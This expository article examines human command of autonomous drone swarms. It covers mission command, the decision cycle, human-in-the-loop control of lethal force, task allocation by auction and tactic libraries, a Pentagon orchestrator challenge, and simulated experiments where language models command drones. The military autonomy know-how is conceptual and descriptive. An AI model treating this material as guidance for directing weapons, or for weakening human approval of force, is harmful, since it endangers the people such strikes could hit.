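# Human Command and Decision Speed in Autonomous Drone Swarm Operations

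## Drone swarms, commander's intent and the decision cycle

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and divide tasks among themselves. The vehicles may fly, drive, float or travel under water, and a military swarm may search an area, jam radios, pose as a larger force or attack. Most military drones have each had their own remote operator, but armed forces now want one person to direct many at once. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes a Pentagon software challenge with this aim. A commander directing many drones can no longer dictate every movement, and has to convey a purpose and leave the details to the machines.

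### What makes a group of drones a swarm

News reports use the word "swarm" loosely. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, uses a stricter definition from robotics research, in which the units of a swarm interact and pursue common goals collectively while responding to their surroundings. The drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang does not meet this definition. Each drone flew a preprogrammed pattern without interacting with the others, so a drone that dropped out would have left a gap. A Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy does not meet it either, although the press called it a swarm. The attack used several remotely controlled drones, and any coordination came from the people flying them.

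Verbruggen's 2021 statement that no true swarm had fought in a war is out of date. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes small groups of armed drones running software from Swarmer, a US-based startup. A person picks the target and decides whether to use lethal force. The software then determines which drone attacks first and when, and each drone adjusts to the movements of the others. One Ukrainian officer's unit had used the software more than 100 times.

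Many cases fall in between. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without GPS, which jammers can block. The operator marks an area on a map, and software computes routes that keep the drones from colliding. The operator switches between drones on a single screen and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The account doesn't describe the drones dividing work among themselves, so this is closer to one person with very good tools than to a swarm. It still seems useful. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, though it gives no totals and does not separate the software's effect from that of other changes.

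Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, is hard to classify for a different reason. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, people piloted the drones remotely, and onboard image recognition took over if the signal lagged or failed. The article puts the threshold for a swarm at about that point, where drones can identify targets themselves and fly without continuous steering. But that threshold measures how independent each drone is, so a hundred drones could meet it without exchanging any messages. By Verbruggen's test, they would still be separate drones.

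NATO had no agreed definition of a drone swarm when the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, published *Defining the Swarm* (2022). The paper proposed a definition based on outward appearance: multiple entities in formation that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. This is sensible for air defence, since a defender watching fifty aircraft approach cannot see how they coordinate and has little reason to care. But how they coordinate is the main concern in a study of command, and the definition covers skilled pilots flying together as well as machines that coordinate themselves. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, is broad in another respect. It sets a minimum of three drones and counts pre-programmed flight paths among the ways of controlling a swarm. The commander's job changes under the narrower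 meaning of a swarm, in which the drones share information and divide the work.

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways to coordinate a swarm. In the most centralised, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns each its task. This can produce a good plan quickly but needs a lot of radio capacity. A hierarchy puts "squad" controllers between the planner and the drones. Drones can also reach agreement by voting or by auction, in which the drone that can reach a spot most easily wins the job, and this works over low-bandwidth radio links. Or they can simply react to one another as birds in a flock do, with no messages for an enemy to jam. In the looser arrangements, nobody can predict exactly what each drone will do. Under any arrangement, the more drones there are, the more the operator has to direct the group as a whole instead of steering individual drones.

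### Commander's intent and mission command

Armies have long had to direct people whose individual actions they could not foresee. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that a commander gained little by intervening continually, because he took over others' work and added to his own tasks until he could not do them all. The U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) recounts this view and describes the modern form of Moltke's approach, mission command, in which commanders give subordinates a purpose and limits and let them choose how to act. The manual's reasoning is that no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important decision in a battle.

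Commanders convey the purpose to subordinates through the commander's intent, which states why the operation is taking place, the key tasks that the force as a whole must perform, and the end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when it is over. The statement should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels below the commander can remember. It is useful when the plan fails, because a subordinate who finds the road impassable can abandon the route and still work towards the result. An Army regulation of 1905 advised against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, since the situation might change on the way. The same reasoning largely applies to a drone out of radio contact.

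The manual's model is an order that Ulysses S. Grant sent to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to move against Johnston's army, break it up, get as far into the enemy's country as he could, and damage the enemy's war resources. He did not set a plan and would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", though he asked to see Sherman's plan early. Sherman sent it within days, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. This is not in Grant's order as the manual quotes it. Sherman seems to have inferred it from Grant's remark that all parts of the army were to act together.

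Much of that order was already in Sherman's head. The Army attributes this understanding to shared training and doctrine, which give officers a common professional language, and to trust built through shared experience. Common sense matters as much but is harder to notice because nobody writes it down. Scharre, who sees great strength in simple orders, points to the paratroopers scattered over Normandy in 1944 and suggests guidance such as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". Taken literally, that guidance would include shooting local farmers. Paratroopers knew not to do that without being told, but somebody has to build the exception into a machine or train its software until it reliably makes it.

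A human subordinate can also query an order. The Army wants commanders to explain their intent in person where possible, so that subordinates can clear up doubts at once, and it wants juniors to feel free to contradict their seniors. Sherman's letter was a check too, since Grant would have seen any misreading in the plan. Software can be built to send a query or display its plan for approval, but this works only if the radio link holds. It is unsettled how far mission command can apply to machines, and the editor of the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), an issue of a West Point journal, lists the question among the defining problems for this generation of officers.

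### The decision cycle

How quickly a force can act on an intent depends on its decision cycle. The best-known version is the OODA loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, in which a force repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Suppose that drones over a road observe six stationary trucks. Orienting means working out what the trucks mean, given the ground, earlier reports, the enemy's habits and the observer's own training and prejudices. The trucks might have stopped because of a breakdown or for supplies, or they might be plywood decoys. The commander then decides to send two drones lower for a better look, and sending them produces new observations, which start the loop again.

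Orientation matters most because it shapes the other three steps. An officer who has concluded that the trucks are a supply column will look for fuel tankers next, consider only the options that suit a supply column, and act accordingly. If the conclusion is wrong and later observation doesn't correct it, going through the loop faster only means the officer acts on the mistake sooner.

Boyd prized speed. Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), which reproduces his briefing charts, includes his advice to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", an idea he drew partly from the air war over Korea. He thought it was even better to get inside the adversary's loop, which means acting again before the opponent has made sense of the last action. The opponent then keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists and grows confused.

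INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, calls the popular summary of Boyd's theory, that the shorter loop always wins, an over-simplification. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* shows why with an invented contest in which side B has the faster loops, but side A can follow how B is reading the situation while B cannot do the same to A. A therefore sets the pace and holds the initiative, though B might recover it if A fails to press the advantage. The example is not evidence about real battles, but it shows that Boyd's theory is about more than how fast each side completes its loop.

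The tasks that armed forces give to swarms affect different parts of this cycle. In reconnaissance, which means going to look or listen for information about an opponent or the terrain, a swarm can cover many places at once. This gives its commander more to observe and more to make sense of.

Electronic warfare means using the radio spectrum to detect, jam or mislead an opponent, and protecting against an opponent who does the same. Most swarms need radio both to coordinate and to receive messages from their commander, so electronic warfare can disrupt both.

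Deception is an attempt to make an opponent believe something false and act on it, for example by flying decoys that look like the main attack. It affects orientation, since the opponent may detect every aircraft correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Human control over the use of force

When a swarm carries weapons, someone has to decide when in the decision cycle a person gives approval. With a human in the loop, the system may not use force until a person approves that particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With advance authorisation, a person approves a class of actions beforehand, within limits of area, time and type of target, and the system then acts within those limits without further approval. A drawn boundary can set some of these limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own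 target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a person had drawn.

Approving every strike takes time. A supervisor with a stop button has to notice the error before the weapon arrives, and an advance authorisation is only as good as the match between the actual situation and the one the person had in mind. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* illustrates the last problem with a brigade that launches a swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the commander's approval to attack the formation still allows the swarm to hunt the tanks one by one, and unclear whether the commander would answer for an unlawful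 strike. Under the U.S. Army's rule for human subordinates, a commander who delegates authority always remains responsible.

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are more common in academic and public debate than in official policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy, even though a four-star general had described something like it as a requirement. The 2023 revision, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. This includes "operator-supervised" systems, which an operator can override and which Just Security treats as the nearest match to a human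 on the loop. Just Security pairs the human in the loop with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The match is approximate because an operator may also select a whole group of targets, which begins to look like advance authorisation.

The hardware doesn't determine the operator's role either. The arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. The Swarmer drones in Ukraine are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that a person approves the target but the software determines when to strike.

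### Platform quality

The Pentagon, which was promoting software at the time, said in an announcement carried by Newsroom America that capable vehicles alone will not bring the advantage and that forces must also be able to use them together. An older view puts less emphasis on command and more on platform quality, holding that the better machine wins. Platform quality is the performance of the individual vehicle: its range, endurance, payload, sensors, reliability, resistance to jamming and ability to survive.

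Decision speed and platform quality are hard to compare because they are not fully separate. Verbruggen observed that small, cheap, disposable drones have tight limits on energy, onboard processing, communications and sensors. A drone with poor sensors or slow processing will impair its swarm's decisions. Numbers partly compensate, since a swarm can keep operating after it loses members. The open questions are how a person can stay in command of many machines that act faster than anyone can follow, and whether decision speed matters more to the outcome than the quality of the machines.

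## How a commander's intent becomes orders for a swarm

Suppose a commander has three long-endurance drones and wants to know whether anyone lands on a stretch of coast overnight. An enemy may be listening for radio signals, so the commander orders, "Watch the coast from the harbour to the lighthouse until dawn. Stay off the radio, but tell me at once if a boat lands." A lieutenant could act on this straight away, but a swarm needs software to turn it into a task with explicit limits, divide the task among the drones and plan their routes.

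### From words to flight paths

The commander first enters the instruction into the machine by speaking, typing or drawing on a map. Drawing leaves less doubt about which piece of coast to watch, but a condition such as "unless a boat lands" is hard to draw.

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a touchscreen system from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed swarms for use in cities. The system converts the operator's gestures into a "target distribution", in effect a map of where the swarm should concentrate. Each robot receives this map and works out its own movements. The operator watches the swarm's progress and sends a new map when the old one no longer fits.

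Next, the software turns the instruction into a structured task, which is a record with fixed fields. For the coast it might look like this:

- Goal: detect any boat that lands between the harbour and the lighthouse.
- Limits: no radio transmissions, with one exception.
- Timing: from now until dawn.
- Priority: reporting a landing comes before staying silent.

The priority is the easiest part to lose, because in the commander's sentence it depends on the word "but". *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler record. It holds an action, the drone or team to perform it, any details such as a place or a camera, and a number from 0 to 1 for the software's confidence in its reading. This suits short commands like "drone two, inspect the bridge". The record has no field for priorities, so the exception for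 landing boats would have to go among the details and could be lost.

The software then breaks the goal into places to visit. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator writes one sentence and a language model marks the places worth inspecting on an aerial map. The system marks a building with a single point but spreads points evenly across water and forest, because a drone sent to one point in the middle of a lake would not survey the whole lake. A coast also needs evenly spread points.

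The system allocates the points one at a time, starting with the farthest, and gives each to the drone that would have the shortest round trip after taking it. Each drone then flies to the nearest point it has not yet visited. This keeps the longest trip short, which matters because the mission ends only when the last drone is back. In simulated searches for a burning house, mean flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 seconds with five, roughly following the formula 332 + 174/N seconds, where N is the number of drones. The 332 seconds are the flight out and back, which every drone has to make regardless of how many others there are. By this formula, adding a second drone saves 87 seconds, half of the most that extra drones could save.

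During execution, the drones fly their routes, keep clear of one another and check their camera images. They report back, and the commander corrects the order if needed. On the silent coast, the drones send almost no reports, so the commander can rarely make corrections and can't tell a drone that has seen nothing from one that has crashed into the sea.

### Who divides the work

Allocation can happen in one computer or among the drones themselves. The four structures that Scharre described would handle the coast differently:

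| Structure | How the drones divide the coast | Radio traffic in flight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | One computer gives each drone its stretch | Heavy, because every drone reports to the computer | An enemy who disables or hijacks the controller has the whole swarm |
| Hierarchy | A lead drone receives the task and directs the others | Moderate, mostly between leader and followers | The followers depend on their leader |
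| Voting or bidding | The drones exchange offers until they agree | Light, but it recurs whenever the task changes | Agreement can take several rounds |
| Local rules | Each drone reacts to the neighbours it can see | None, if the drones can sense one another | Nobody can predict exactly where each drone will go |

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* describes a Pentagon video of a test on 8 January 2026, in which one "brain" drone led three expendable attack drones against three simulated tanks. The video's narrator said the leader drone identified the targets. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told the outlet that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts may be true if "identify" meant finding targets that the operator had already chosen, but the difference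 matters for determining who was in command.

*UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a local rule. Each drone has an intended position relative to its neighbours. It measures the actual gap to every neighbour within sensing range, subtracts the intended gap, and moves to reduce the difference. If two drones should be 500 metres apart but are 600 metres apart, each moves towards the other. A drone with several neighbours adds up the corrections. The drones can then hold a line along the beach without any of them knowing the whole plan.

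Scharre thought that the best swarm would change its structure as conditions changed, and that an operation could use different structures in different phases. This seems right for the coast. A central computer can divide the shoreline while the drones are still on the ground and can communicate freely, and local rules can take over after take-off. But the division may be out of date an hour later. Scharre also warned that very specific central plans can be brittle when the situation changes fast, even if the radio works perfectly.

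### A small auction

Suppose the drones bid for three stretches of the coast, and each drone would need the following number of minutes to reach them (the figures are invented):

| | Harbour | Beach | Cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Drone C | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The simplest auction assigns one stretch at a time to the drone that can get there soonest. Drone A wins the harbour because it can arrive in 4 minutes. Drone C then wins the beach because it needs 7 minutes and Drone B needs 9. Drone B is the only one left, so it has to take the cliffs, 12 minutes away. The drones fly 23 minutes in total, and no drone watches the cliffs for the first 12.

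The assignment went wrong at the start, when drone A got the harbour because it was one minute closer than drone B. Saving that minute lost more time elsewhere, because B had no other good option. Prices can show how much a drone would lose by taking its second choice. Each stretch has a price in minutes, which starts at zero. A drone adds each stretch's price to its flying time there, claims the stretch with the lowest total, and raises that stretch's price by the gap between the drone's lowest and second-lowest totals.

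Drone A's total is lower for the harbour (4) than for the beach (5), so it claims the harbour and raises the harbour's price to 1. Drone B's total for the harbour is now 5 + 1 = 6, still below its 9 for the beach, so B takes the harbour and raises the price by 3, to 4. A's total for the harbour would now be 4 + 4 = 8, so A switches to the beach at 5 and raises the beach's price to 3. Drone C's totals are 12 for the harbour, 10 for the beach and 6 for the cliffs, so it takes the cliffs.

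The total is now 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 minutes, the lowest of the six possible assignments, and every stretch has a drone over it within 6 minutes. Working versions of the auction add a small amount to each bid so that ties cannot stall it. No drone needed the whole table, but the drones had to announce their bids, so under radio silence they would have to hold the auction before launch.

### Choosing tactics from a library

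Before language models were good enough to interpret orders, commanders usually chose tactics from a menu. A tactic, also called a play, is a ready-made group behaviour that the commander can adjust. The most fully documented system of this kind is CCAST, which one of the OFFSET teams built so that a single person could deploy up to 250 air and ground vehicles.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes the four parts of the swarm system: the vehicles, a planner used before the mission, an interface for the commander, and a dispatcher that passes orders to the vehicles. For the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the CCAST team had 183 vehicles, 139 aerial and 44 ground. They were cheap commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each.

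The library holds tactics such as watching a building, cordoning off an area, following something and exploring indoors, each with its own requirements. To watch a building, CCAST needs four drones with forward-facing cameras for the sides and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander only has to point at the building. Unless the commander names particular vehicles, the dispatcher finds free ones with the right cameras and picks those closest to the building. This is roughly the first of the two auctions above with an added equipment check, and it can fail in the same way. Each drone then plans its own route on board, so CCAST combines central allocation with decentralised navigation.

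The commander works in virtual reality, standing over a three-dimensional model of the battlefield. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes three levels of detail for choosing vehicles: the commander can give individual call signs, name a group by its label, or leave the choice to the dispatcher. Specifying each vehicle takes longer. To watch the coast, a commander could draw a shape along the shoreline, choose the surveillance tactic and leave the rest to the dispatcher.

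Most of the work happens before take-off, when planners arrange tactics into a mission plan and test it in a simulator. A tactic can start when the mission starts, when earlier tactics finish, or when the commander gives a signal. At Fort Campbell, the first phase usually gathered information, the second used it to locate an important target, and the third secured that target. The commander signalled the start of each phase and could add tactics by hand as information came in. If a tactic failed, a synthetic voice announced it ("Surveil failed"), and a side panel listed what every group was doing.

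Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can run such a swarm, though their workload measurements need closer examination. The two commanders in the study had helped develop the system. The drones could also identify what they saw more easily than in war, because printed tags represented enemies, civilians and explosives, and a drone only had to read the tag.

CCAST would be a poor fit for the silent coast. Its vehicles send their positions and status over a mobile-phone network to the dispatcher, which relays them to the commander and the other vehicles. Its small aircraft can also fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so a watch until dawn would need constant replacements. The system can automatically swap in a fresh drone when a battery runs low, but people have to change the batteries.

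In another OFFSET team's final exercise, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an operator gave the swarm its orders with a mouse, an engineer looked after the vehicles' health, and the commander used the software only to follow events. The commander's intent therefore reached the swarm through the operator, who could notice an odd order and ask about it. However, this arrangement needs three people, while CCAST needs one.

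A library of tactics lets the commander predict roughly what will happen, because somebody has already written, tested and named each one. But if nobody has written "watch a coast silently and break silence only for a landing", the commander has to assemble it from other tactics or do without.

### The orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon announced a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a person's instruction into coordinated tasks for vehicles of different kinds and makers. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, set out the terms in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). It offered up to $100 million in prizes together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The software should accept spoken, typed and touch-based orders. Lieutenant General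 Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted people to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

The Pentagon's focus had shifted from buying drones to using them. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that Replicator, the warfare group's predecessor, had tried to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly and missed a delivery goal. Earlier Navy swarm trials were modest, with one using about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another using choreographed flight.

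Companies had until 25 January to apply to the competition, and nobody could join after the first round. Each round, or "sprint", covers a harder part of the problem, and a company that fails to complete one is eliminated. Companies that succeed can move straight into follow-on contracts. Breaking Defense reported that entrants had to be ready to begin testing within ten days of selection, with further sprints over the next six months.

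The guidance for companies, as quoted by Breaking Defense, includes a sample command that tells a group of vehicles to stay where they are, save their batteries and await new orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Like the order for the coast, it combines a standing task, a limit and an exception. The software must also keep working when the connection comes and goes. It must show operators realistically what they can and cannot communicate, which is easy to overlook but may be one of the more important requirements, because operators might otherwise assume control they no longer have.

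On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's account includes no winning company or test scores, and the department promised to publish results when the challenge is complete. The sprints were originally due to end in the summer, so the challenge seems to be running late. Its management may also have changed. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* made one office the joint integrator for all the department's uncrewed and autonomous programmes, and by November an official of what appears to be the same office was speaking for the orchestrator. Without published results, the best evidence on plain-language command comes from university and company experiments, nearly all of them in simulation.

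### What language models have managed

In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six language models control of ten simulated drones. Each model received a mission in ordinary language and carried it out by calling tools, which are fixed software functions such as "take off" or "go to this position". After each step, the model received updated information about the drones and chose the next step. Nobody intervened during the flight.

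The missions were to cover a rectangular area, to form a star without collisions, and to collect readings from ground sensors and decide whether to switch on irrigation. The models attempted the area mission twice over, once with a planning tool that calculated where each drone should go and once without it. Every model had ten runs at each version. The four models with the better overall results succeeded this often:

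| Model | Area, with planning tool | Area, without tool (easier test) | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The two columns for the area mission use different success criteria. With the planning tool, a run succeeded only if every drone reached its assigned place, landed and switched off its motors, with no collisions. Without the tool, a run succeeded if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and nothing collided. GPT 5.2's perfect score without the tool therefore doesn't show that it covered the area. It scored 20% with the tool largely because it failed to land and shut down the drones after they had reached their places. The comparison is more informative for GLM and Grok, which did better with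 the tool even though the test was harder.

The irrigation results are the most worrying for conditional orders to a swarm, such as "Break silence only if a boat lands." The rule was to irrigate if average humidity was below 57% or the temperature was above 30°C. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT tended to irrigate when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have.

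These models mostly date from late 2025, and researchers have since tried stronger ones. In 2026, Sautenkov and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. Their swarms of up to five simulated drones located a fire, road collision or oil spill in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%). In a comparison of the three models, each completed the planning in every mission.

The newer models probably don't account for the whole improvement, because the task was different and in some ways easier. A mission succeeded if at least one of the reported pictures showed the incident. The median mission sent back 37 pictures, and for forest fires typically only 57% of them showed the fire. The researchers had also removed most of the geometry from the language model's task. In an early version, one model silently changed the scale of the map coordinates, which shifted every route. A fixed tool now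 does the allocation and dispatch. The better models and the reduced task probably both contributed to the high success rate, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Smaller models also matter, because a commander cut off from the internet may have to run the orchestrator on a local computer. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) tested how well eleven small open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, could write behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching plan built from actions, conditions and simple connections, such as "do these in order" or "if this fails, try that". Before a tree could run, a conventional program checked that it was well formed and used only actions on a whitelist.

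The researchers trained one of the better models further on 2,063 artificial examples and tested it on 50 new commands. The share of its trees that passed the check rose from 0% to 72% when its instructions contained no sample answers, and from 94% to 98% when they contained two. These figures measure how often the plans were valid. They are weak evidence that the swarm did what the user wanted, because a valid tree can still send the drones the wrong way.

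Spoken commands add another source of error. Ameri and colleagues generated artificial commands in 14 voices with 11 accents, transcribed them with speech-recognition software, and had a small language model match each one to one of 13 actions, such as inspect, land or return. They ran 10,000 trials. The system got both the action and the addressee right 51% of the time in clean audio and 42% in noisy audio. Many of the errors were homophones, such as "drone too" for "drone two". After they told the model to expect such confusions, accuracy rose to 70% in clean audio and 63% in noisy audio.

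The researchers also measured how often the system wrongly carried out a critical command such as "abort" or "land". The correction cut this rate from 0.32 to 0.07 in clean audio and from 0.41 to 0.15 in noise. They made the test deliberately harsh by dropping the addressee from some commands and corrupting others, and no human operator was there to catch mistakes. Even so, 63% is far from what a soldier would want from a voice link next to a running engine.

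### Where the translation fails

Ambiguous wording causes some failures. In the voice experiment, the model had difficulty distinguishing "abort", which ended the mission and made the drone return or land, from "suspend", which made it hover and wait. A person who says "stop what you are doing" might mean either. If the commander of the coast watch says it because a patrol boat is approaching, hovering could be the worst choice.

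The standard remedy is read-back, in which the system repeats its interpretation and waits for approval. Under the policy that Ameri and colleagues propose, the system carries out an order when its confidence in the interpretation is high, asks for confirmation when it is doubtful, and asks the speaker to repeat the order when confidence is low. Critical commands need confirmation even when confidence is high. The system rejects an order that the drone cannot currently obey, such as landing when it is already on the ground. Confirmation takes time, and they acknowledge that a system that asks too often becomes unusable. Read-back also doesn't help if the commander approves the interpretation without thinking.

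Other failures come from unstated limits. "Stay off the radio" plainly covers video sent to headquarters, but it is less clear whether it covers short messages between drones or a failing-battery warning. The commander may also assume that no drone will fly low over the harbour and wake people there, which a lieutenant would probably work out without being told.

A whitelist can only rule out actions that are never acceptable. If "send picture" is on the list because the drones need it to report a landing, CommandSwarm's check would also pass a plan that sends a picture every minute. Simulating the plan before execution would catch this problem better, because planners can watch the whole mission and count the transmissions. CCAST's planners used their simulator to find places where drones would block one another. But a simulation can show only what its makers have modelled. Brown and Adams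 note that their simulated batteries behaved differently from the real ones. That was acceptable for studying congestion, but would be less acceptable for planning a watch that has to last until dawn.

An easier check is to show the commander the plan. In the system that Sautenkov and colleagues built, the operator sees the proposed points on the map before the drones leave. Five of the 11 failed missions failed because the model had placed no point near the incident. An operator who knew the area might have noticed the gap, but the researchers did not test the system with human operators.

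Priorities can also conflict. On the coast, a drone may run low on power just as a boat appears. It may not get home if it stays to watch, but nobody will see who gets out if it leaves. CCAST settles such cases with a fixed rule that sends an aircraft home when its battery falls to a set level. The rule is predictable, but a commander who would accept losing a cheap drone to see the landing needs to know about it beforehand.

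Orders that make sense individually can also conflict. CCAST's missions often began with many surveillance tactics at once, so the aircraft competed for the same airspace. A blocked drone had to hover while it looked for another route, which used up its battery. The planners therefore divided the area into regions and gave each region its own start signal.

Language models create another version of the problem when they complete the main goal but not the rest. Iannoli and colleagues added automatic reminders to address this. If a model tries to finish while drones are still in the air, the software tells it to check their state and complete the missing steps. The reminders seem to have been only partly effective, given how often GPT 5.2 still failed to land its drones.

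Finally, an order that was clear when the commander gave it can become outdated. Suppose the commander tells two drones to follow a boat, and the software turns this into a fixed position on the map. Five minutes later the boat has moved on, but the drones are still at that position. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by storing the order in relation to the boat instead of the map. At regular intervals, a language model compares the order with the latest positions of the drones and their targets, and issues a correction if the positions no longer match the order. Between these checks, the drones keep formation by the local rule described earlier.

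The researchers prove a limit on how far the formation can drift between checks. After t seconds, the error is at most

e^(−λt) × (error at the last check) + (w/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

Here w is the largest combined disturbance from things like wind and a moving target, and λ is larger when the drones have better-connected neighbours. The first term shrinks as the drones correct themselves. The second grows but never exceeds w/λ, so a steady wind pushes the formation out of position by only a limited amount. The proof assumes, among other things, that the drones keep the same neighbours between checks.

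This guarantees the drones will stay close to the formation they received. The language model determines whether that formation is the one the commander wanted, and the proof only assumes that the model's error stays below some limit. The checks also need current positions for the drones and the boat. On the silent coast, the software at headquarters would not have those positions until a drone broke silence.

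## How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It depends mostly on how often each vehicle needs help and how long the help takes. A drone that needs a new instruction every minute takes far more of its supervisor's time than one that needs attention only when something breaks.

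### The basic calculation

Neglect time is how long a drone works well enough with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right, including the time spent working out what is wrong. Suppose that every drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds. The supervisor spends 10 seconds on drone A, which then works unattended for the next 60. In those 60 seconds the supervisor can help six other drones for 10 seconds each, and gets back to drone A just as it needs help again. The fan-out is therefore seven:

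fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60/10 + 1 = 7

The commander decides what counts as "well enough." If a coast watch commander is satisfied with a look at each cove every ten minutes, a drone can drift off its route for a while and still do its job, so its neglect time is long. A commander who wants to know about every boat within a minute has to correct the same drone sooner. A fan-out figure therefore means little without the performance standard used to calculate it.

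The answer of seven also assumes that the drones need help strictly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption by adding waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The waiting time in the formula is the sum of these two delays. If each interaction in the example involves 5 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls to 60/15 + 1 = 5. Even this is meant as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a particular person will manage.

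When several drones need help at the same moment, some have to wait. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes cargo drones that an operator flies by hand only in the final minutes. Suppose each one flies itself for 18 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of manual control (the figures are invented). The basic formula gives 18/3 + 1 = 7 drones, but the operator can handle seven without delay only if they arrive three minutes apart. If all seven arrive together, the last one has to circle for 18 minutes near the front line. The Ukrainian drones take off one after another, which should help space out their arrivals.

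### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences, changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and answered questions from a simulated superior. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds. Typically, someone had forgotten to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or had let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it.

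More automation helped less than one might expect. Even in the most automated version, where the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36%. In the other versions, the reduction was as high as 67%. One version was supposed to save operators' attention by warning them of busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. Instead, operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of their four aircraft, and in the busier sessions they were not really in control of them. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

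The supervisor's workload is another reason to stay below the calculated maximum. With seven drones in the first example, the supervisor is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone takes up 10 of every 70 seconds, so the supervisor reaches 70% with about five drones, even if no drone ever has to wait.

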